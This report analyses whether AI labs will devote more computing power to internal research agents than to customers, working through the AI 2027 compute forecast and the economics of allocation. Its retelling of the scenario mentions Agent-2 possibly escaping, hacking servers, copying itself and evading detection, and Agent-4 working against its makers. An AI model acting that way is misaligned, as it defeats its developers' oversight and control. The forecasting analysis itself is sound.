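# Will AI labs use more computing power for their own research agents than for customers?

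## What counts as internal and external use

AI labs are companies that build large artificial intelligence models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They train and run their models on specialised chips in data centres. Because these chips are expensive and in short supply, every lab has to divide its computing power, or compute, between serving customers and doing research that it hopes will produce better models.

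Some forecasters expect labs to shift compute towards research as models become able to do AI research themselves. In the most prominent example, the April 2025 scenario AI 2027, the leading lab moves its chips from serving customers to automated research inside the company. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that labs may gradually release less, because automating their own researchers could be worth more than selling access to their models, and because selling access lets competitors use those models too. Whether such a shift is under way depends largely on which uses count as internal and which as external.

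### What a lab does with its chips

Labs use chips for training and inference. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output improves. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes some computation.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the AI 2027 supplement on chips, sorts a lab's compute into six categories. Training runs produce the models. Synthetic data generation uses existing models to write training material for new ones. A model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the lab keeps the good ones. Dean guesses that OpenAI had to generate about sixteen tokens with one of its models for each token worth keeping. Experiments test research ideas at small and large scale before the lab commits to a full training run. Research agents are AI models that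 do research inside the lab, such as writing code and designing and running experiments. External deployment means running models for customers and the public, through apps, subscriptions or paid programming access. Monitoring uses a cheaper model to check what the other models read and write. Monitoring and research agents are the two smallest categories.

Research agent compute is easy to confuse with experiment compute. Suppose an agent thinks of a change to the training method, writes the code for it and starts a job that trains fifty small models. The agent's thinking and coding count as research agent compute, while training the fifty models counts as experiment compute. This distinction can change the answer to the report's question, because training the models may well use far more compute than running the agent.

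The boundary between training runs and experiments is also unclear. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, separates the final run, which produces a model that the company releases, from everything that leads up to it, including models that nobody outside the company sees. At the three companies examined, final runs accounted for between about a tenth and a quarter of research and development compute spending. A large model that a lab trains but decides not to release could count as either a training run or an experiment.

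Labs use several makes and generations of chip, so analysts convert them to one unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the industry's main AI chip in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide.

The conversion is inexact. Dean compares chips mainly by their speed at arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 8-bit numbers. The two methods agree on the H100 but can disagree on other chips. Arithmetic speed is also only a proxy for inference performance, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Dean expects labs to have a specialised inference chip by 2027 that equals 100 H100s in arithmetic speed and 200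 in memory bandwidth. If a lab ran its research agents on such chips, the agents' share of its capacity would depend on whether one measured arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

Internal use looks much smaller relative to customer use when measured in tokens instead of chips. Dean estimates that in 2024, about 75,000 H100s at OpenAI processed about 800 trillion tokens for customers, and 1,000 H100s processed about 250 billion for employees. Customers thus got over forty times as many tokens per chip, partly because Dean assumes that employees used a much larger model. Spending is also a misleading measure, but less so. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so a dollar of research compute probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final training run.

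### Why the split matters

One argument for optimism about AI safety is that customers will force developers to fix models that behave badly, by complaining, leaving, suing or refusing to pay. The forum post *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* gives the economic reason, which is that companies usually cater to what their customers want, and those that don't generally lose out to companies that do.

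In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use past cases to support the argument that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and headed for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause these outcomes. They also offer a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety in their recommendation algorithms without suffering in the market, partly because a social harm, unlike a car crash, is very hard to trace to a particular product.

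Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) extends the argument to AI far more capable than today's. He argues that governments, the press and a company's own board would all resist the release of a very powerful system that might run out of control, so a lab that could show its system was safe would have a large commercial advantage. Commenters on the post replied that the market rewards a lab for solving the problems that block a sale, and that a lab that solves only those may end up with a system that merely looks safe.

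All of these versions require a product, because the pressure comes from buyers or from people who object to a release. A research agent that never leaves the lab has neither buyers nor a release. Stix and colleagues therefore judge that labs have weaker incentives to invest in safety for the models they deploy internally. Some incentive remains, because an agent that breaks code wastes the lab's own time, and a lab that trains one model for both internal use and customers will carry over some of the fixes its customers demanded. But as a larger share of AI use takes place inside labs, customers can correct less of it.

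### Three measures and an invented lab

There are at least three reasonable ways to put a number on the split.

*Agent share* is the compute a lab uses to run research agents, divided by the total compute it uses to run those agents and serve customers. It excludes compute the lab uses for anything else.

*Internal inference share* counts synthetic data generation as well as research agents. It is the compute used for those two purposes, divided by the total compute used for them and for serving customers.

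*Research share* is all the compute that goes to training, data generation, experiments and research agents, divided by the lab's total.

Take an invented lab with 100 units of compute. It spends 20 on training runs, 30 on synthetic data, 18 on experiments, 6 on research agents, 24 on customers and 2 on monitoring. (The monitoring figure roughly follows a rule of thumb of Dean's: if the monitor costs a tenth as much to run as the models it watches, and checks half of what they read and write, it needs a twentieth of their compute. For this lab that makes 1.5 units.)

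| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent share | 6 ÷ (6 + 24) | 20% |
| Internal inference share | (6 + 30) ÷ (6 + 30 + 24) | 60% |
| Research share | (20 + 30 + 18 + 6) ÷ 100 | 74% |

The same chips are therefore 74% internal by research share but only 20% internal by agent share. Somebody could quote the 74% to show that AI companies have turned inward, or the 80% external agent share to show that they still work for their customers.

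The measures also respond differently when the lab reallocates computing power. If it moves 12 units from customers to experiments, research share rises from 74% to 86%. Agent share also rises, from 20% to 33%, although the lab is running as many agents as before. If it instead moves 10 units from training to research agents, agent share rises from 20% to 40%, while research share stays at 74% and customers keep the same amount of computing power.

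Customers can get more compute even if their share of it falls. If a lab grew from 100 to 400 units of compute while the customers' share fell from 24% to 12%, customers would go from 24 units to 48. This is realistic at the rate leading labs have been adding chips, so a forecast that customers will get a smaller share is compatible with their getting much more compute.

### Hard cases

Some uses of compute do not sort neatly into internal and external.

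An engineer at the lab may work with the same coding assistant that customers pay for. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", so by their definition the assistant is not internally deployed, even when the engineer uses it. For counting compute, it makes more sense to classify use by its purpose. The engineer is doing AI research, so the tokens belong with those used by research agents. Dean classifies employees' early use of new OpenAI models the same way. The customer feedback argument leads to a different answer again, because thousands of outsiders are testing the same assistant. If a colleague in sales uses it to draft letters, that use is internal but isn't research, and it doesn't clearly fit any of the three measures.

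Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the labs' models from their own data centres. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Anthropic pays for the chips used for this and books all of the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, and estimates that this choice changes a lab's total by around 10 to 25%. The lab may also be unable to reassign these chips to research. That is a good reason to leave them out when measuring how a lab divides the computing power it controls, but not when measuring how much of its models' work is for outsiders. If partners used another 10 units to serve the invented lab's customers, counting those units would lower its agent share from 20% to 15%.

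Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the better ones. Making the attempts is inference, and Denain and Wu describe the whole method as inference-heavy. Dean nevertheless counts it as training, as this report does in its three measures. This choice affects internal inference share, but not agent share or research share. If 12 of the invented lab's 20 training units went on such attempts, counting them as internal inference would raise its internal inference share from 60% to 67%.

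Finally, a lab may give a new model to selected customers before anyone else, or only to them. According to a commenter on *Why AI safety should be for profit*, Anthropic gave its Mythos model first to a small group of trusted partners so that they could find and fix security flaws. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Stix and colleagues quote, classes deployment to private customers as external, which seems right for counting compute. But a few selected partners will notice less than millions of users would, and complain less publicly.

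### Three separate claims

Each measure goes with a claim about labs, and people who discuss the subject often slide from one claim to another.

One claim about research share is that research already takes most of the labs' compute. This looks right for the recent past. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* cites an Epoch AI estimate that inference took only about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, though the article puts inference's share at close to half or higher now. Company accounts do not settle the matter because they categorize spending differently. For instance, the research firm Sacra notes that Anthropic's expense for "compute and infrastructure" includes spending beyond serving customers.

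Another claim is that most inference will be internal. Generating synthetic data could make this true on its own, even at a lab with hardly any research agents.

The strongest claim is that research agents will use more compute than customers, which means an agent share above 50%. If this is true, the claim that most inference is internal must also be true, since internal inference consists of the agents' compute plus data generation. Research as a whole would also use more compute than customers, and would take most of the lab's compute unless monitoring grew very large. These implications don't hold in reverse. At the invented lab, research takes most of the compute and most inference is internal, but customers get four times as much compute as the research agents. Showing that labs use a lot of compute for research therefore does little to show that their agents will overtake their customers.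 Even Dean, who forecasts that research and internal inference will both be well above half at the end of 2027, expects customers to be using about twice as much compute as the research agents.

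## The AI 2027 forecast, line by line

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Dean's forecast accompanies, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American lab called OpenBrain. During 2027 OpenBrain hands more and more of its research to its own models, and by December it has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. The story depends on how many AI agents OpenBrain can run as researchers. To calculate that number, Dean estimates how many AI chips the world will have, what share of them the leading lab will use, how the lab will divide that share among its activities, and how many agents it can run on the portion it sets aside for them.

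Dean is least confident about how the lab divides its compute, which is the step that matters most for whether agents will use more than customers. Dean calls this division "a best guess not an informed forecast", but labels the estimates of the world's chips and of the lab's share "uncertain but informed". Dean also labels the agent count "informed", although its starting figure, 6% of the lab's compute, comes from the best guess. Dean warns that everything after the lab's share depends heavily on AI improving as fast as it does in the story, where AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding in March 2027.

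### From the world's chips to one lab

Dean expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate combines two trends. Each year, chips do about 1.35 times as much computation for a given area of silicon as the year before, and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area.

The production figure depends on advanced packaging, which connects a processor closely to its memory, and on the fast memory itself. Dean expects suppliers to double their raw capacity for both every year but lose part of the gain because each generation is harder to make. Silicon production isn't a constraint before 2028. In 2023, AI chips took up at most about 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

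The leading lab's share of the stock grows too. Dean uses OpenAI as a stand-in for whichever lab is ahead, and estimates that it had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, roughly 5% of the world total. Dean expects the leader to have 15 to 20% by the end of 2027, because its main cloud provider builds aggressively for it, it spends about $90 billion on its own data centres, and the big labs together crowd out smaller companies that rent chips. With ten times as many chips in the world and about four times the share, the leading lab would have roughly forty times as much compute.

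### How the lab divides its compute

The table summarizes Dean's forecast of how the leading lab uses its chips. The bottom row is the average amount of compute in use during each period.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 28% | 35% |
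| Research agents | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Total (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 12 million | 15 million |

Even the 2024 column is an estimate. Dean checked the customer figure against a February 2024 tweet by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Dean scaled this up for growth during the year and for new models that write long chains of reasoning, added users' input, and arrived at about 2 trillion tokens a day. For research agents, Dean assumed that 1,000 employees each had a model generating text for about 16 minutes a day.

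AI 2027 forecasts little change before 2027. From 2024 to 2026, customers' share of computing power falls by five percentage points, and the combined share for experiments and research agents rises by five. Most of the change comes in 2027, in the part of the forecast that depends on AI automating research.

Training runs fall from 40% to 20% of the lab's compute because it stops doing large pre-training runs, in which a new model learns from a huge body of text, and spends 2027 improving the big model it trained in 2026. Training compute still grows during the year, from about 2.1 million to 3 million H100e, but the lab's total compute more than doubles.

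Experiments gain the most. Dean reasons that once AI does most of the research work, the lab has plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them. Experiments therefore get more than five million H100e in the last quarter of 2027, compared with about 10,000 in 2024.

By the same reasoning, Dean expects research agents to reach 6% in early 2027 and stay there, because the lab already has more research labour than it can use and extra agents would take chips away from the experiments they need.

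Dean gives two main reasons for the decline in customers' share of compute. Internal work becomes more valuable, and the lab delays releasing its best models because they speed up its own research so much. Dean adds in a footnote that the lab might sell sensitive capabilities, such as AI for cyber defence, to selected companies and institutions before a general release. Those buyers would probably pay high prices for early access, so the lab could earn more from less compute.

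Dean labels the last column "racing", after the story's ending in which OpenBrain decides not to slow down. This column has the sharpest change in the forecast, with customers' share of computing power falling from 18% to 13% in one quarter while the share for experiments rises from 28% to 35%.

(The monitoring row doesn't quite fit Dean's own rule of thumb, which would make it 1% in the last quarter. The 4% in the table makes sense if the lab also monitors its synthetic data and experiments. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between agents and customers.)

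### Agents stay behind customers

The three measures from the previous section, applied to Dean's figures, give these results:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent share | 3% | 9% | 13% | 23% | 25% | 32% |
| Internal inference share | 39% | 43% | 46% | 62% | 61% | 68% |
| Research share | 65% | 68% | 70% | 77% | 78% | 83% |
| Customers' compute (H100e) | 82,500 | 300,000 | 1.12 million | 1.4 million | 2.16 million | 1.95 million |

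Research agents never use more compute than customers in the AI 2027 forecast, but the gap narrows sharply. Customers use 33 times as much as the agents in 2024 and a little over twice as much at the end of 2027. The agents' share is still only 32% by then, even in a scenario where AI research is fully automated and the company is racing.

In the AI 2027 forecast, most inference becomes internal in early 2027, but only because synthetic data generation counts as internal inference. Without it, customers account for more than two thirds of the remaining inference in every period. Research uses more than half of the lab's computing power from the start, so the lab never switches from mostly serving customers to mostly doing research.

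In Dean's supplement, research agents take 6% of compute, but a reader who sees that compute "concentrates towards research automation" could reasonably think they take most of it. In the usage table, "research automation" means running the agents, but in the summary it covers the whole automated research effort, including the experiments and the data. Dean also adds up synthetic data, experiments and research agents in a row called "Total Internal", which rises from 25% to 63% and passes customers in 2026, by 30% to 28%.

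However, the result is sensitive to how the lab divides its research compute. If the lab moved a fifth of its experiment compute to research agents in the last quarter of 2027, the agents would have a 13% share, the same as customers. The ranking therefore depends at least as much on Dean's judgement that experiments are worth more than additional agents as on Dean's assumptions about customers.

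Customers' compute also grows. Their 13% share at the end of 2027 is about 1.95 million H100e, almost 24 times what they had in 2024. Their compute falls only in the last quarter of 2027, by about a tenth from 2.16 million.

### What each customer chip has to earn

Dean also forecasts the lab's revenue, which goes from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027. Dividing revenue by the compute that serves customers gives the amount that each H100e has to earn in a year:

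| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Average H100e serving customers | 82,500 | 300,000 | 1.12 million | 1.8 million |
| Revenue per H100e | $48,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $78,000 |

Dean describes the growth in customer compute as "roughly proportional" to the growth in revenue. This is about right until 2026, with revenue per chip falling slightly, but in 2027 revenue per chip nearly doubles.

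A chip can earn more without the lab charging more per token if the lab finds ways to run equally good models with less computation. Each chip then produces more tokens, and customers may buy them all at the old price. Dean expects large gains of this kind. Competition normally passes much of such a gain on to customers as lower prices, but Dean's figures imply that the lab keeps most of it.

In 2024 the lab spends about $22,000 to $24,000 on compute per H100e, depending on which of Dean's two cost figures one uses, so a chip that serves customers brings in about twice what it costs. In 2027 the cost falls to about $9,000 to $11,000, a wide range because Dean's quarterly spending adds up to $120 billion while the annual figure is $100 billion. A chip serving customers then brings in seven or eight times its cost. To charge that much, the lab needs a product that its rivals can't match, or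 customers who care little about price.

Dean's explanation is that the lab moves from selling chatbots to selling "drop-in remote workers", AI agents that do the job of an office employee. A company might pay much more for one of those than for a chatbot subscription. Dean also draws on a projection by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which looked at how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to get from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. That time has been shrinking, and a leading AI company that did it in four years would set a record but still fit the trend.

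The shift of compute away from customers depends on this higher revenue per chip. At the 2024 rate of $48,000 per chip, the chips serving customers in 2027 would earn about $88 billion, which is less than the lab spends on compute. To earn the forecast $140 billion at that rate, the lab would have to give customers about 27% of its compute, almost the same share as in 2026.

### How 6% becomes 600,000 agents

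Dean's last step converts the agents' share into a number of agents. In the first quarter of 2027, 6% of the lab's 7 million H100e is about 400,000. Dean assumes that the agents run on the specialised inference chip described earlier (equal to 100 H100s in arithmetic and 200 in memory bandwidth), so the lab needs 4,000 of them. Dean also forecasts the chip itself, imagining a device with 60 times the area of an H100, hundreds of stacks of memory on top, and a cost of about $600,000.

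Dean expects the best model of early 2027 to have about a thousand times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023. To estimate its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Dean starts from an estimated 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, and multiplies by the square root of a thousand. The result is about 6 trillion, which Dean rounds up to 10 trillion. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 5 terabytes.

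Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. After the model itself and 1.8 terabytes for miscellaneous purposes, 11 terabytes remain. Many copies of an agent can share one set of parameters, but each copy needs its own working memory, which stores the results of processing the text it has read and written so far. For 20,000 tokens of text, Dean's calculation is:

20,000 tokens × 50,000 numbers per layer × 250 layers × 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 bytes = 25 gigabytes

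The 2 accounts for the two sets of numbers the model stores, and the 0.1 for a common technique that stores fewer of them. Dividing 11 terabytes by 25 gigabytes gives 440 copies per chip.

With that many copies, each one is fairly slow, producing 45 tokens a second. To produce one more token for every copy, the chip has to read the whole model and all the working memories, which total 16 terabytes, and it can read 720 terabytes a second. A thousand chips would run 440,000 copies at this speed.

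The lab could instead run fewer, faster copies. At the other extreme, Dean spreads one model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Each copy then produces about 1,350 tokens a second, but 1,000 chips run just 1,000 copies.

Dean chooses a point in between, with 300,000 copies each running at 230 tokens a second, or about twenty times the speed of human thought. The arithmetic works if the lab divides its 4,000 chips into 1,000 groups of four, spreads the model over each group, and runs 300 copies on it. At each step, a group reads 5 terabytes of model and 7.5 terabytes of working memory, which four chips can do 230 times a second.

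By the last quarter of 2027, the lab has 10,000 of these chips for its agents. Dean also expects automated research to have shrunk the best model to 2 trillion parameters while making it far more capable. The lab could then run 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. (In the supplement's summary, Dean gives the number of copies as about a million.) The 600,000 copies would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, roughly eleven times Dean's estimate of how many all of OpenAI's customers read and wrote per day in 2024.

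This calculation doesn't show how many agents a lab would want. Dean takes the 6% as given and admits to guessing "naively" at the balance between running more copies and running them faster. By the same arithmetic, a lab that set aside 12% could run twice as many agents, so the large number of copies in the story isn't evidence for the 6%.

With their special chips, Dean's research agents have the memory bandwidth of 2 million H100s at the end of 2027. If the models that serve customers still ran on chips with the H100's balance of arithmetic and bandwidth, they would have the bandwidth of about 1.95 million H100s, even though they have more than twice as much compute in H100e. Bandwidth is arguably the better measure for comparing two kinds of inference. But the lab could also use the new chips for customers, and the customer models would then have more bandwidth than the agents.

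### What OpenBrain releases, and when

In the story, OpenBrain sells its models as usual until the end of 2026, when it releases Agent-1-mini, a version of its main model that costs a tenth as much. But in January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason, but the AI Futures Project makes clear that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research. A footnote adds that further training is still improving Agent-2 quickly, so there is no particular reason to turn it into a product yet.

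In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3 and runs 200,000 copies of it on 6% of its compute. By May it has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3 and does not plan to soon. In June it runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and uses another 25% of its compute for their experiments.

Competition ends the wait in July, when the other American labs release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, which is less capable than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. It is a huge success, and many new apps and start-ups follow. According to another footnote, OpenBrain designed the model to be cheap to run so that public demand would not slow its internal work.

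This launch barely shows in the compute forecast. Customers' share of compute falls from 19% in the second quarter to 18% in the third, while the amount they use rises by about 25%, more slowly than the lab's total. That seems low for the most useful AI product ever sold. It is possible if the small model needs little enough compute to run, or if OpenBrain charges a lot and turns some customers away, which would fit the high revenue per chip.

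OpenBrain never sells the full Agent-3, and its successor, Agent-4, also stays inside the company. In October a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, and the story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with a more transparent model, and consumers still have no access to the most powerful systems. In the other, the race ending, OpenBrain builds Agent-5 and uses it internally from November. Senior officials get expensive, restricted access in December, and the public gets Agent-5 in mid-2028.

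Dean's usage table ends in December 2027, when customers have their smallest share, 13%. It doesn't cover the period after Agent-5 goes on sale and begins to transform the economy. OpenBrain might well need to give customers a larger share again by then, so the 13% could be a temporary low.

### How the forecast has held up

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a clarifying note to *AI 2027* in November 2025. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their median estimates, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. The last columns of Dean's table therefore describe faster progress than those median estimates.

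In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the forecast, found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. They judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The overall grade is low partly because, according to a footnote, seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, and they averaged the results by category so that these would not dominate.

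Other estimates also support the early steps of Dean's chain. Dean had forecast that there would be 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the leading lab would have about 9% of them, or 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates 16 million worldwide and 1.7 million for OpenAI. The scenario Europe 2031, which builds on Dean's global estimates, puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year, almost exactly as predicted. It forecasts that growth will slow sharply by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print patterns on silicon.

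These checks concern how much compute exists and who has it, but one of the grades may also bear on how labs use it. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that, as of February 2026, no leading lab had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Dean had expected a run several times larger than its predecessor to finish around then. If total compute grew on schedule and the largest run did not, labs must have used the additional chips for other things, such as smaller runs, experiments or customers. But Lifland and Kokotajlo stress that they are very unsure about this estimate, since labs no longer publish their training compute.

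Two other results matter more for the 2027 columns. One is that AI was speeding up research at the labs less than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this is mainly because they overestimated the speed-up in early 2025. By the end of that year, it was about what they had thought it was at the start. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the scenario's authors explained that it came out before a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. Dean's shift towards research depends on agents being very useful, so if they take longer to become useful, the shift should come later too. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the events of 2027 would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

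The actual race is also closer than the one in the story, where OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the lead among the top American labs is zero to two months. In the story, OpenBrain can keep its best models to itself for half a year before competitors force it to release something. A lab with a two-month lead would face that pressure much sooner, and would find it harder to charge customers seven times the cost of the compute they use.

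The authors have since changed their view of the timing considerably. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their forecasts for automated coding about a year and a half earlier, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added two new ways of predicting that date, one based on how much AI speeds up the labs' programmers and one based on revenue, but their forecasts moved only slightly.

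The biggest revision came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Dean co-wrote. It started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the central estimate is right, AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, a level that OpenBrain reaches five months later in the scenario. All the co-authors now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring an AI so good at research that a lab would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. If that happens, Dean's 2027 columns would be tested roughly on schedule, though the leading lab would have much closer competitors than OpenBrain had, unless the gap between the labs has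 widened since February.

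## How a lab chooses between customers and research

Dean expects customers to get a smaller share of the leading lab's chips, partly because internal work will become more valuable. Whether that leads the lab to move chips away from customers depends on how valuable the internal work becomes compared with what customers would pay for the same chips.

Economists approach this kind of choice by comparing what one more chip would earn in each use. A lab that wants to earn as much as possible over the long run should move a chip from customers to research if the research will add more to its expected future profits than customers would pay today, and stop when the next chip would earn the same in either place. The chip's cost doesn't affect the comparison, because the lab pays for it either way.

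A lab will usually stop moving chips from customers to research before it has moved them all. It tries its most promising research ideas first, so each additional chip adds less progress than the one before. It also drops its least profitable customers first, so each additional chip it moves costs it more in lost profit.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab with a million chips considers moving 10,000 of them from serving customers to research for a year. Each chip earns $35,000 a year from customers, after all costs except that of the chip itself, so the lab would give up $350 million.

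In return, its research goes slightly faster, and at the end of the year it is two days further ahead of its rivals than it would have been. Suppose each extra day of lead is worth $100 million a year, because customers pay more for the best model, and that the rivals need two years to make up the two days. The lab also discounts future money by 20% a year, since it might need the cash sooner or not survive to collect it. The two days are then worth

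$200 million ÷ 1.2 + $200 million ÷ 1.2² = $306 million

The lab should leave the chips with its customers. But the result is close, and a moderate change to any one input reverses it:

| Change | Value in research | Value with customers | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $306 million | $350 million | Customers |
| Research gains three days instead of two | $458 million | $350 million | Research |
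| The lead lasts three years instead of two | $421 million | $350 million | Research |
| Customers bring in $25,000 per chip instead of $35,000 | $306 million | $250 million | Research |
| The lab discounts by 5% a year instead of 20% | $372 million | $350 million | Research |

Research is also worth more than serving customers if a day's lead is worth $115 million a year instead of $100 million. But if rivals catch up within one year, the two days of lead are worth only $167 million, and serving customers is worth twice as much.

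A better model tends to do more research per chip and also more work for customers, because an agent that can write the code for an experiment can probably write a bank's software too. For a lab to shift computing power from customers to research, AI's value as a researcher therefore has to grow faster than the value of the work the lab can sell.

A lab's accounts show its average revenue per dollar of compute, which is a poor guide to how much the last chip added earns. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or about two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. But *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of the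 year. If that was also true of the second quarter, each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in more than six dollars of revenue.

Despite that rate, Anthropic left some customer demand unmet by cutting users' quotas at peak hours. One possible explanation is that it valued its research very highly. Another is that many of those users pay a flat monthly fee, so letting them use more would have brought in little extra money unless it kept them from leaving. The six-dollar average is compatible with both explanations.

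### Why training and serving might cost about the same

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* looks for the way to give users a model of a certain quality with the least computing power, without considering what research is worth.

A lab can often get the same quality by using more computing power for training and less for inference, or the reverse. If it trains a smaller model on more data, training uses more computing power but each answer uses less. If it lets a weaker model reason at length, or generate many answers and pick the best, it needs less computing power for training but more for each answer.

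Let T be the compute that goes into training a model, and I the compute for running it for users over its lifetime. Suppose users notice no difference as long as

T^a × I^b = constant

If the lab increases T by 1%, it can then reduce I by about a/b percent. The change costs 1% of T and saves a/b percent of I. It pays as long as the saving is larger than the cost, so the cheapest mix is where they are equal:

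T = (a/b) × I, or T/I = a/b

When a and b are equal, the lab should use the same amount of compute for training and inference. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ arithmetic operations) for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference, its total falls from 101 to 20 zettaFLOP with no loss of quality. If ten times the training compute let the lab cut inference compute by a factor of 100, a/b would be 2, and a lab with 300 zettaFLOP should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. One side gets more than ten times as much as the other only if a/b is above 10 or below 0.1.

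The evidence that a/b is near 1 comes from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson. As a rule of thumb, they found that each technique could cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other increased by somewhat more than a factor of ten. When answers are easy to check, generating many of them can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute, but this takes a millionfold increase in inference compute. When answers are hard to check, the limits are about tenfold for training and 30-fold for inference.

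Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI used roughly as much computing power to serve its models for a year as to train one model. It counted each of the 100 billion words a day that Altman said OpenAI generated as one token, which comes to about 36 trillion tokens a year. Models at the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much computing power in training as in inference, so training one model took as much as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

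The argument is most likely to fail if a lab runs out of trade-offs that make its model cheaper to run. If the lab has already used every known method and serving the model still accounts for most of its costs, it can't do much more to reduce them.

### What parity leaves out

The formula compares training and inference over a model's lifetime, but a lab budgets its compute by the year. Suppose a lab trains each model one year and serves it the next, using the same amount of compute for both, while its total compute triples annually. Each year, the model it is training uses three times as much compute as the one it is serving, so customers get a quarter of the total. If the lab's compute stopped growing, they would get half. An equal split over each model's lifetime therefore implies that customers' share rises when growth slows, whatever happens with automated research.

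T also covers only the model that customers end up using. Final training runs are a tenth to a quarter of research compute by Denain and Wu's count, so if customers got as much compute as the final run, they would get between 9% and 20% of the lab's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts customers' share at OpenAI in 2025 at roughly half. If OpenAI's final runs were in Denain and Wu's range, it used four to ten times as much compute to serve customers as it did for final runs.

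The evidence for a/b comes from techniques applied to single models, and there is no particular reason to expect the same exponents for a whole research programme. This weakens one possible defence of the result, which is to count all research compute as T because experiments also lead to models that need less compute to run.

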